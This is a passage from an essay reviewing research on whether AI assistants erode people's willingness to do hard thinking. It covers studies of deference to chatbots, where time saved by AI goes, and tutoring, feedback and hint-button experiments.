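This method probably overstates how often people surrendered, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own. A participant could think about the bat-and-ball problem, decide on 10 cents, ask the chatbot, get the same answer and be counted as having surrendered.

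The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall, but people consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the questions where its advice was wrong, so they lost about 27 correct answers for every 100 times they consulted it. They followed the wrong advice 80 times out of 100, which means that in about two-thirds of those 80 cases they would probably have been wrong anyway. Some of them may still have given up thinking, but the chatbot didn't make their answers worse.

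Following the chatbot was also fairly sensible. Participants had no reason to suspect sabotage, and an ordinary chatbot would have got most of the questions right. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, they averaged about 51% correct, against 46% for people working alone. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational when the AI is more reliable than the person.

In the second and third experiments, everyone had to answer one of the seven questions, chosen at random, without the chatbot. This gives a rough check on whether having AI for the other questions made people try less. Participants who had no time limit, pay or feedback got the unaided question right 47% of the time in the second experiment and 42% in the third. In the first experiment, people who never had the chatbot averaged 46%. The check is rough because the experiments recruited different people and the unaided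 question sometimes came before anyone had used the chatbot much. Still, these results show no clear sign of the drop that Liu and colleagues found when they took a chatbot away.

### A difference in the tool or in its use

One objection to Shaw and Nave's distinction between offloading and surrender is that it describes how people use a tool, so it can't show that AI differs from earlier tools. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes two people who each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the main argument. Counting their uses would miss the difference. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users, treats offloading and surrender as two ends of a spectrum.

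People can surrender to older tools too. Shaw and Nave use GPS as an example of offloading, but a driver who follows every instruction without noticing the route has stopped navigating. A student can copy an absurd answer from a calculator without asking whether it makes sense. These examples weaken Rismanchian and colleagues' argument that calculators and spreadsheets didn't cause the loss of knowledge they found in the ALEKS data because those tools left the reasoning to students. Rismanchian and colleagues didn't study calculators in the same way, and Hembree's Grade 4 result suggests that calculators can sometimes do harm too.

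The tool still makes a difference, because it limits how much of the work a person can hand over. Earlier tools required people to do some of the thinking, which AI often makes optional. A student with a calculator has to decide which numbers to multiply in a problem about mixing two liquids, but with a chatbot she can hand over the whole problem. The analyst had to know which columns her spreadsheet should add. Now she can get a finished forecast without knowing how it works.

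How much this matters depends on what people lose by not thinking. Shaw and Nave measured only the mistakes people make by following bad advice, which should become rarer as AI becomes more accurate. But people would still lose the benefit of practice even if every answer were right.

There is little direct evidence on whether handing over all the thinking does more lasting harm than handing over only the arithmetic. In a small study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), 54 people wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or alone. In the first session, 83% of the chatbot users couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. But Margondai and colleagues treat the study as suggestive at most, partly because other researchers have since documented problems with its analysis and reporting. The quotation test also measured memory of a text that the chatbot had largely written.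 A fairer comparison would randomly assign students to use a calculator, a chatbot that does only arithmetic or a chatbot that solves whole problems. After a term, all of them would work without help and choose the difficulty of their next problems.

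## Where the saved time goes

Defenders of AI usually reply that it takes over dull work and leaves people more time for hard problems. The assistant saves the analyst almost three hours every Monday. If she spends them on hard problems, she could do more hard work than before, even if she stops building forecasts by hand.

### Is there only so much thinking to do?

In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, Andy Masley argues that thinking usually gives people more to think about, just as work creates more work. A new car factory, for example, needs mechanics, and the mechanics need tools that someone has to make. He compares the worry about AI to the mistaken assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for everyone else. Masley credits the name "lump of cognition fallacy" to Louis Anslow, who runs the Pessimists Archive.

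One of Masley's examples is watching a film. A viewer lets other people invent the story, write the music and design the sets, yet nobody calls this lazy, and a good film can occupy someone's thoughts for days. He also points out that shops, keyboards and street addresses follow standard patterns so that people hardly have to think about them. If there were only a fixed amount of thinking to do, people today would think much less than their ancestors did. Masley considers it clearly false that they do, though he cites no measurements.

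The argument refutes the idea that handing over any thinking must leave a person thinking less. It doesn't show that people will spend the saved time on something hard. The analyst will always have more questions about the northern stores, but her time and energy are limited, and she may prefer to answer emails.

Masley also advises against handing over thinking that builds knowledge a person will need later, shows care for someone else, is a valuable experience in itself or would be deceptive to fake. He also wouldn't leave a high-stakes decision to a tool he didn't fully trust. Much of a beginner's routine work could build knowledge they will need later, so Masley is closer to Zohar and colleagues than he may seem. One reader of his post objects that AI threatens thinking more than maps or search engines do, because people form their opinions by refining what they write.

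### How much time a faster tool frees

A tool that speeds up a task doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on it, because they may do more of it. Let t be the time each unit of the task takes, and let the quantity people do vary as t^(−ε). The elasticity, ε, measures how strongly the quantity responds. If ε is 0.5, for example, cutting t by 1% raises the quantity by about 0.5%. Total time is the time per unit multiplied by the quantity, so it varies as

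t × t^(−ε) = t^(1−ε)

Suppose the analyst writes ten routine reports a week, each taking an hour, and an assistant halves the time per report:

| Elasticity (ε) | Reports per week | Total time | Total time compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 hours | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 7.1 hours | 0.71 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 1.5 | 28.3 | 14.1 hours | 1.41 |

If ε is below 1, she has some time left over. If it is above 1, routine reports take up more of her week than before, leaving less time for the northern stores. This could happen if the store managers found out how quickly she could produce a report and all started asking for their own.

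The elasticity probably varies a lot between tasks. A company needs only one Monday forecast, but the amount of software it wants may be almost endless. The formula also covers only the time spent on the task itself, not how the analyst uses any hours saved.

### What workers did with the time

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including teaching, accounting and software development. Those who had used a chatbot at work reported saving an average of about 3% of their working hours, or 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. The average was 0.7% for teachers and 6.1% for marketing professionals.

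Of those who saved any time, 85% said they spent it on other work tasks, and 29% said they did more of the same task. Only 7% took more breaks and 6% had more leisure. (People could give more than one answer.) Among software developers, 37% did more of the same task, compared with 15% of teachers. This may be because teachers have a fixed number of classes to prepare, so they would have less reason to do more preparation when it takes less time.

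Most people therefore kept working, although some may not have wanted to admit to taking breaks. But respondents weren't asked how hard the "other tasks" were, so these could have been difficult analysis or filling in forms. The savings were also small. Fourteen minutes, possibly split into several pieces, isn't long enough to make much progress on a hard problem, and people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them.

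More recent savings may be larger. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of workers who had used AI at work said it had cut one or two hours from their tasks. This figure doesn't show how they spent the time they saved.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured work time from software records instead of people's memories. In an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, a randomly chosen half got Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and document programs. Over six months, people who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%. They replied to about as many email conversations as before, so saving time on email doesn't seem to have led them to handle more of it.

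These users also gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes during the working day with no email activity. Workers had averaged 26 hours a week before the experiment. Dillon and colleagues couldn't see what people were working on, so the gain doesn't show that they spent more time on hard problems. Half an hour of copying figures would count as much as difficult analysis. The number of documents people were mainly responsible for writing didn't change, and the researchers saw no sign that people had taken on new responsibilities.

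Time in meetings also stayed the same, even though people used Copilot most often there. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that AI summaries may make meetings more useful, so people hold more of them, which would be an elasticity of about 1. But it finds more support for a simpler explanation. People can change how they handle their own inboxes, but they can't shorten a meeting unless their colleagues agree, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

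### More work

AI could give the analyst more work, such as twice as many reports or an extra hour each evening. It could also give her more varied work, such as designing the company's website as well as forecasting its sales. Neither change necessarily makes her work harder, and only harder work would fulfil the promise that AI frees people for hard problems.

The best-known evidence that AI leads to more work comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026), who spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, they report that people worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. People often did more without being asked, and many found the extra work rewarding in itself.

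Ranganathan and Ye observed the company two days a week, followed its internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. They describe people writing code by hand while AI wrote an alternative version, or reviving long-postponed tasks because AI could work on them in the background. According to Isarta's summary of the study, *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, engineers also had to correct code their colleagues had written with AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognized the pattern from his own work and called the boost in productivity exhausting.

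These employees don't seem to have become unwilling to work. But this was one company, with no comparison group, and it might have become busier in 2025 for other reasons. Working faster and on several things at once can also be tiring without involving any hard problems. It might make hard problems more difficult to solve, if people no longer give one thing their full attention for long.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined working hours using a much larger source, diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which Americans recorded how they spent their day. People in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure, mostly giving up time with other people rather than screen time. Emory Business' *Artificial intelligence and the extended workday* (2025) puts the increase in working hours in highly exposed jobs at almost 10%, which would add about three-quarters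 of an hour to an eight-hour day.

The researchers measured exposure by comparing AI patents with job descriptions, so they didn't know whether any particular person used AI. Most of the diaries also date from before ChatGPT, and other changes in office work over those two decades could have lengthened the same people's working days. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to AI that helps employers monitor their staff. If that is right, some people are working longer because their employers monitor them more closely, and their longer hours don't show whether they are willing to do hard work.

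Humlum and Vestergaard knew who used chatbots from their survey, which they linked to Danish employment records. They found no effect on working hours two years after ChatGPT's release and ruled out an average change of more than 2%. Official records may miss unpaid work at home, which a diary would include, but regular Copilot users in the Microsoft experiment spent about 50 minutes less each week on email outside working hours. The evidence that AI lengthens the working day is therefore mixed, and it is weakest in the studies that observed who used AI.

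### More varied work

There is better evidence that AI changes the mix of tasks people do. In Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8% in workplaces that didn't. Many of the new tasks involved producing content with AI, such as marketing copy, but about 35% of the AI-related ones consisted of checking its output or making sure people followed rules about its use. AI also created work for people who didn't use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new work because of AI, mostly dealing with students who used one.

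*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) examined how programmers changed their mix of tasks. GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code, gave free access to its coding assistant, also called Copilot, to people who maintained popular open-source projects. It chose them using a secret ranking, so developers just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar. The study compared these two groups over two years.

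Coding made up about 49% of recorded activity for developers who just qualified for free access, and about 44% for those who just missed it. Project management, such as sorting through users' complaints and reviewing other people's contributions, made up about 30% for those who qualified and about 40% for those who missed out. Developers with free access also contributed to about 15 more projects that were new to them and tried more programming languages.

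These differences are too large to come only from the developers who used Copilot. Only about 16% of the developers who just qualified ever used it, compared with 10% of those who just missed out. To produce the ten-point gap on their own, Copilot users would have had to reduce their project management by more than 60 percentage points on average, but it made up only about 40% of activity to begin with. Some developers may have changed what they did because their colleagues used Copilot, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Hoffmann told GitHub in an interview, *Inside the research*, that the effects were strongest in the first year. The increase in coding peaked at about 10% and later settled at about 2.5%.

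Even if the shift is real, it may not be towards harder work. The developers did more of the task that Copilot helps with, as one would expect if people do much more coding when it gets easier. Surveys suggest that they also preferred coding to project management. Calming an angry user or turning down a volunteer's contribution may be harder than coding, and the developers did less of that kind of work. The study counted actions on public projects, so it couldn't measure their difficulty.

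Shiwei Ye's (2025) study of open-source projects run by US public companies comes closer to the optimistic view. After GitHub released Copilot, senior developers became more productive at coding, while junior developers created more valuable projects. Ye's explanation is that ordinary code no longer proves much about a programmer's ability, so juniors who want to advance turn to creative work that does. On this account, they use AI to do more ambitious work because employers reward it, and juniors whose employers don't would have less reason to do the same.

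### Harder work, but for whom?

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). They used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work, and estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of that work. These figures imply that about a sixth of all their work wouldn't have been done without Claude.

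Some of the new work was ambitious, including experiments that would have taken too long by hand. One researcher described having many copies of Claude try different approaches to the same problem. But the new work also included documentation, dashboards and small repairs that nobody had got around to.

For most kinds of coding task, people reported spending somewhat less time in total while producing much more. This happens when the elasticity is a little below 1. For example, if each task takes half as long and people do 80% more tasks, their total time falls by only 10%. Anthropic acknowledges that its data don't show where the remaining saved time went.

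The company also analysed 200,000 records of its staff using Claude to write code. Between February and August 2025, the average difficulty of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Over the same period, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input more than doubled, to about 21, and the messages people sent per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. An employee could therefore finish harder tasks than before with less effort.

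Some of the interviews suggest the opposite. One employee said Claude helped them "persist on tasks that I previously would've given up on immediately". Others said starting a task took less energy, so they put things off less. Liu and colleagues saw some people give up sooner after losing a chatbot, but these engineers still had theirs. The same person might persevere with a hard problem while Claude is available and give up quickly when it isn't.

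These results come from unusually keen users at a company that sells the tool. Their answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. Current models are much more capable than the ones they used, so people may now hand over even more work.

None of these studies measured how hard people found the work that filled their saved time. An employer could find out by giving an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its analysts, then messaging all of them at random moments during the week to ask what they were doing, how much effort it took, how likely they thought they were to fail and how much of the work AI was doing. If saved time goes to hard problems, the analysts with the assistant should report more hours of difficult work done themselves than the others do. The employer would need to compare hours rather than shares of the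 workday, because an analyst who used AI only for routine work and then went home early would spend a larger share of her day on hard work without doing more of it.

### When AI can do the hard part too

All of this assumes that there are still hard problems to solve. In 2026 AI solved many of the hardest ones in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

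People in other fields also give AI difficult work. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Fortune (*Worried about AI taking your job*, 2026) that he gives Claude increasingly sophisticated tasks he might otherwise have given to a research assistant.

The strongest objection to the idea that AI frees people for harder problems is probably that the saved time helps only if they work on those problems themselves. Suppose AI saves an analyst time on her forecast, and she could use that time to investigate why profits fell at the northern stores. A correct explanation is worth 20 units to her. Working alone, she has a 60% chance of finding it, and the effort subtracts 6, so the investigation is worth 12 − 6 = 6. With an assistant that finds the explanation only 20% of the time and takes 2 units of effort to use, the investigation is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so she does the work herself.

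Then a better assistant finds the explanation 80% of the time for the same 2 units of effort, so using it is now worth 16 − 2 = 14. She will still investigate alone only if she values what she learns from it at more than 8. She has stopped doing the hardest part of her job, even though she is as willing to work hard as before and has more free time than ever.

One possible reply is that she will find new problems, as Masley's argument suggests. In October 2026, for example, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a paper refuting two long-standing assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An AI model had produced the proof, which gave the two researchers something new to think hard about as they simplified and strengthened it. But they are experts who cared about the subject, and a model might be able to do the simplifying too. A person who only wants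 to know whether a statement is true has little reason to work through its proof.

New problems also keep people working hard only if people don't hand most of the thinking to AI. So for the optimistic view to hold, people need a reason to do hard work even when AI could do it for them. They might want to understand the answer, enjoy the work or have to take responsibility for the result.

Responsibility often means checking what AI has done, which can be hard work. An Anthropic security engineer recalled a clever solution from Claude that was dangerous in a way only someone with experience would notice. Some of the engineers worried that they would lose this ability, because they need coding skill to supervise Claude but get less practice when Claude writes the code. They also used to learn how the surrounding system worked while tracking down errors by hand, which happens less when Claude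 goes straight to the problem. Others weren't concerned, and one thought the lost skills would come back if they were needed.

### What programmers say about the work that is left

Programmers differ in how much they still enjoy their work. One Anthropic engineer with 25 years' experience described the change as the end of an era, because being good at programming had been a large part of their job satisfaction. Another said that spending the day prompting Claude was "not very fun or fulfilling". A third had expected to be bored or scared by now, but was excited to get much more done and had realized they enjoyed the results of coding more than coding itself. The Fortune journalist had also written about developers who were excited by Anthropic's coding tool but depressed that their role was shrinking to managing it.

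These comments are about intrinsic motivation, not willingness to work hard. But someone who worked hard because they enjoyed the craft might put less effort into a job that no longer involves it.

It may matter whether people can choose which work to hand over. Wu and colleagues think ChatGPT makes later work seem duller because it takes over the interesting parts of a task, but they assigned the tasks their participants used it for. Anthropic's engineers often gave Claude the boring parts. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of the work Claude helped with themselves, and one said they were less likely to use Claude the more excited they were about a task. Some also kept work for practice. One engineer occasionally solved a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when Claude could easily have done it.

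## Tools and rules that keep people doing the hard part

The Anthropic engineer who sometimes solves a problem by hand has to remember to do it and want to. Researchers have tried to make practice depend less on willpower by changing what help an AI gives, who decides when that help appears, what people learn about their own habits, and which part of a job the AI does. They mostly measured learning. Some recorded how much people practised or how they felt about the work, but none measured willingness to work hard while holding skill equal.

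### Tutors that raised scores

One approach is to have the AI give hints instead of answers. In the Turkish maths classes, this largely prevented the loss on the exam, but students did no better than with a textbook. Two other trials of AI tutors had better results, but it is hard to say why because of what the comparison groups received.

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, built a tutor on OpenAI's GPT model and wrote detailed instructions for each lesson so it would behave like an experienced teacher. In autumn 2023, 194 students took one lesson with the tutor at home and another in class, where they worked in groups with an instructor. One group started with the tutor and the other with the class, and they swapped the following week. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports a preliminary analysis in which students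 averaged 4.4 on a test after the tutor's lesson and 3.6 after the class. They gained about twice as much from the tutor, which implies that they started at about 2.8. They also said they felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

The students in class were in a lesson that moved at one pace for everybody, not struggling alone with hard problems. Kestin and Miller think the tutor did better because students could set their own pace and get personal feedback. So a carefully built tutor can apparently beat good teaching at introducing a topic. We can't tell from the trial how much the tutor's careful instructions mattered, because no group had an ordinary chatbot.

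The second trial took place in Benin City, Nigeria, in the summer of 2024. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, invited first-year students at nine public secondary schools to an after-school English programme. About half were interested, and a lottery decided which of them got in. In twelve 90-minute sessions, pairs of students shared a computer and talked to Microsoft's Copilot. A teacher gave them an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked around the room keeping them on task. The researchers wrote the prompts to encourage "desirable difficulties", challenges that help students learn, instead of direct answers.

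Students who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. They scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their regular end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the programme had. These effects are small to medium by the usual labels, but large for a six-week school programme.

Students who lost the lottery had only their normal schooling, so the trial measures the combined effect of about 13 hours of extra English, a trained teacher, a partner and a chatbot. The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* accepts that the trial can't isolate the chatbot's effect, but argues that the chatbot probably mattered a lot because other tutoring programmes in the region tend to achieve less with more time. A third group with the same sessions and teachers, but textbooks instead of Copilot,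 would have been a better test.

De Simone and colleagues also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of the programme. This assumes that every extra day helps as much as the days they observed. But students decided how often to come, so those who attended most may have been the keenest. Gains also usually slow as a course goes on.

### A button that shows the best move

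The Turkish experiment lasted four sessions, so it does not show whether people learn to use an AI sensibly over a longer period. Stefanos Poulidis and two researchers from the Turkish experiment, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, tested this over 12 weeks with chess club members. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 players had at least a year's training, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150.

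*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes an experiment in which everyone played training games against a computer set to their own level. The program alerted players when a position had a best move but didn't show them the move. After they moved, it either confirmed their choice or showed them what they had missed and why it mattered. The only difference between the groups was that one, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move before they made their own.

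Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without a button for on-demand AI help improved by 64%, and players with it by 30%. The gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This follow-up makes the experiment more convincing than those that tested people only in the minutes after they lost access to the AI.

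Players used the button more over time instead of learning to limit themselves. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth, or once every three or four moves. They knew this was bad for them, and one said it wouldn't help against human opponents. Strong players overused the button too. It did less harm to players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learned less than similar players without it.

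The first of two mechanisms the researchers propose is that the help button replaced useful struggle. Asking for help did the most harm in positions that were hard for a player but within reach, which educational psychologists call the zone of proximal development. Asking for help with trivial or hopelessly difficult positions made little difference. This fits the idea of desirable difficulty, but players chose when to press the button, so the comparison between positions is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

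The second is that players with the button completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this alone would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. That would explain a little under half of the difference between the groups, and the rest would come from differences in how much players learned from each game.

The drop in games played may matter more to the question of willingness than the lower scores do. These people had chosen chess as a hobby, and they trained less when an easier way to play was available. Many said pressing the button made them feel they had accomplished less, which resembles the loss of meaning that Zohar and colleagues predict when AI replaces effort. But the players still had the button when they trained less, and nobody measured whether they also put less effort into schoolwork or their jobs.

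The button gave away the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't show that all help on demand is harmful. It also doesn't show that players would have been better off without the program. Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part. However, the people who signed up may have been keener to begin with.

### Feedback and points

Simply telling people about the risk might not help, since players who knew they were overusing the button kept pressing it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried the more specific approach of showing people what they had just done. They analysed results from 704 adults in the United Kingdom, who practised ten fraction problems and then tried six more without AI.

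Most participants practiced with a chatbot that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if they explicitly asked for it. Some of these participants also got "metacognitive" feedback, which is about a person's own thinking. After each problem, they received a short note on how they had used the chatbot, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for next, but no instruction to ask for less help.

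Others got points that depended on their effort. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no AI or had asked it only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. Another group got both the feedback and the points, and the last group worked without a chatbot.

Before collecting data, Maier and colleagues registered three predictions. People with only the chatbot would do worse on the test than people without it. Feedback would reduce requests for complete answers and raise test scores, and so would the points.

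| During practice | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Only the prediction about feedback held up. Across the combined groups, people who got feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for chatbot users who didn't, a difference of one correct answer for every three people. Those who got feedback did roughly as well as people who had practised without AI, but no better.

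The results for answer requests and test scores could each still be due to chance. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.05 for answer requests and 0.06 for test scores.

The improvement in scores is also surprisingly large for such a small change in behaviour. Feedback cut requests for full answers by about five percentage points, or one request for every two people. Across all chatbot users, a difference of that size was associated with about 21% higher odds of a correct test answer, but feedback raised the odds by 51%. Feedback may have helped in some other way, perhaps by making people pay closer attention to the solutions. Chance may also have inflated its effect.

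People with feedback were as likely as others to ask for a complete answer at least once, but after asking for one, they asked for the next one too in 56% of cases, compared with 70% without feedback. If using AI makes people more likely to use it again, as Liu and colleagues suggest, then just after the first request would be a sensible time to intervene.

The points made people use the chatbot less, but they did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers. People who got only points also reported more mental effort than those who got only feedback, in practice and on the test, but they didn't score higher. This doesn't contradict the finding that paying people for effort can lead them to choose harder problems later, because those payments were real money and Maier and colleagues didn't offer a choice of difficulty afterwards.

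The most useful result may be that the first prediction failed. People who had only the chatbot did not do significantly worse on the test than people who had practised alone, whereas Liu and colleagues did find a loss with similar problems. Maier and colleagues point out that their chatbot started with guidance, so people had to deliberately ask for an answer. Fewer than 40% of the chatbot-only group ever did, while in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, most chatbot users used theirs mainly for answers. But Maier and colleagues also told people in advance that they would take a test without AI, which may have encouraged them to practise. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to vary the chatbot's default behaviour and the warning independently.

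### Who has the ideas

Learning isn't the only reason to keep people involved in the hard part. In Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, the concern is also whether the work is any good and whether people like doing it. The researchers had 285 university students write a 1,000-word story alone, and another the next day with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each student one of three roles for the second story:

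| Role | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | AI proposes, student accepts or rejects | AI writes, student accepts or rejects |
| Planner | Student | AI writes, student accepts or rejects |
| Partner | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

All three groups took about the same time, but approvers' stories did worse. Readers rated overall quality on a seven-point scale, and the change in ratings from the first day to the second was 0.43 points less favourable for approvers than for partners. The gap between approvers and planners was smaller and might be due to chance. Approvers' stories also resembled one another more, because the AI had nudged different writers towards similar plots.

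The results on satisfaction point the same way but are less certain. On the second day, planners and partners reported more satisfaction with the process than approvers did. Approvers' ratings of their own flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7. But Hosanagar and Ahn found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how much their ratings changed. In essays written afterwards, approvers expressed less pride in their stories, and one felt "super removed from the content".

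The approver's role was deliberately extreme, with instructions telling students not to contribute any ideas. Few people who use AI at work are so restricted. The AI was ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old, and a current model might write a better story from scratch. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to persist as AI improves, because they think people want to feel that they shaped the result.

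This may help employers more than a rule against AI would. If the analyst at the retail chain investigates falling profits in the northern stores, she could decide which explanations to test and let the assistant collect the figures and draft the report. The experiment suggests that she might enjoy this more than approving the assistant's theory, and that it might take no longer. The experiment doesn't show whether she would also work harder when the assistant was unavailable, because every participant wrote the unaided story first.

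### Trying first, and other rules

Many teachers tell students to attempt a problem before asking AI. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested a version of this rule and expected it to work. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, a second could also ask an AI tutor questions throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. Everyone then took a test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

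Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two tutor groups (p = 0.066) isn't firm evidence that waiting is harmful, but it doesn't support making students wait.

The students with free access read for nearly six minutes on average before asking the tutor anything, and asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared. Fischer and colleagues think these students had been saving up points of confusion that the others could clear up at once.

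This seems to conflict with the chess experiment, but the tasks differed. A chess player who presses the button skips choosing a move, which is the skill she wants to practise. A student who asks what a term means still has to understand the explanation and connect it to the rest of the chapter. The Berlin students also couldn't gain free time by taking shortcuts, because they weren't able to finish early. They had the tutor for less than half an hour, and even the chess players pressed the button less than half as often in the first week as they did at the end.

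Fischer and colleagues had students read first, so the usual classroom rule of attempting a problem first might still help in maths. In the Wharton article, Hamsa Bastani suggests two similar restrictions: making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting how many hints they can request in a session. Neither was part of the chess experiment.

Advice about when to give help is also unsettled. Poulidis recommends limiting AI assistance on problems within the learner's reach and allowing it freely elsewhere. The Wharton article suggests that designers consider giving help only on problems within reach. The two are compatible if a tool gives alerts or hints on those problems and saves full answers for the others, but nobody has tested that combination. The alerts alone are also unproven, because both groups of chess players got them.

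Supervised assessment has better evidence behind it, but only for stopping students from using AI during a test, which the ALEKS placement tests suggest it does. It doesn't necessarily make them practise beforehand, as the Turkish students with the open chatbot showed.

Regular periods of unaided work are mostly a proposal. An employer might have its analysts build one forecast a month by hand, much as pilots might fly part of a route without the autopilot. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that this would work, because its doctors still did some examinations without AI. If the AI caused the fall in their detection rate, occasional unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. A hospital could test the idea by giving a random half of its doctors unaided practice with feedback on what they missed.

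### What built-in friction costs

The most obvious drawback is the extra time. Suppose the analyst's employer makes her build one in four of her Monday forecasts by hand. Each takes her three hours instead of ten minutes, so the rule adds about 37 hours of work a year, or nearly a working week. That may be a reasonable use of time for a newcomer who is learning the skill, but it is mostly wasted on a colleague who already has it.

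Restrictions can also backfire. Maier and colleagues cite research suggesting that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, whom restrictions should help most, and make them depend on the system more.

Other people will switch to an AI without restrictions. Maier and colleagues also cite evidence that users may get around a tool's restrictions when an unrestricted AI is available, and one nearly always is. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides people in asking AI for help while they solve problems. Participants retained more than they did with a baseline tool, but one said that with ChatGPT they would have "just pasted the whole code". A school that chooses a restrictive tool for its lessons still can't control what students use at home.

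It is also debatable whether anyone should protect adults from convenience. A person who asks AI to fill in a tax form usually wants the form completed and isn't trying to learn about tax. Maier and colleagues accept this and recommend holding back answers only when the goal is to learn. But an AI often can't determine the goal. The same request for a forecast could come from a trainee who needs the practice or a manager who will never build one.

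Even when people want to learn, a designer may be wrong about what would help them. Students in the Berlin experiment thought it best to read for about 16 or 17 minutes before turning to the tutor. Those who had to wait came closer to doing so but seem to have learned less. Fischer and colleagues warn against paternalistic rules based on such beliefs.

Letting people restrict themselves would avoid some of these objections. When asked what kind of training they would want in future, 40% of the chess players who had the button chose no tips, the most common choice. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid the temptation. An app could offer to lock the button for a month, which would respect the player's judgment while making it harder to give in during a difficult game. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already offer learning modes that emphasize guiding questions, but a mode that someone can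 switch off whenever work gets hard is a much weaker commitment than a month-long lock.

### Are these only "band-aids"?

Liu and colleagues doubt that changes like these can solve the problem. They think AI that asks guiding questions, or limits on how long people use AI, might help a little, but they call such fixes "band-aids" because people would still be constantly tempted to hand over their thinking. They would rather developers build AI to support people's long-term ability as well as their immediate satisfaction, like a good mentor who sometimes refuses to help.

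The chess experiment is the best evidence for their pessimism. The participants were motivated and understood the risk, yet their use of the button more than doubled. The feedback on fractions helped only slightly, if at all, and nobody knows whether people would start to ignore it after a few weeks.

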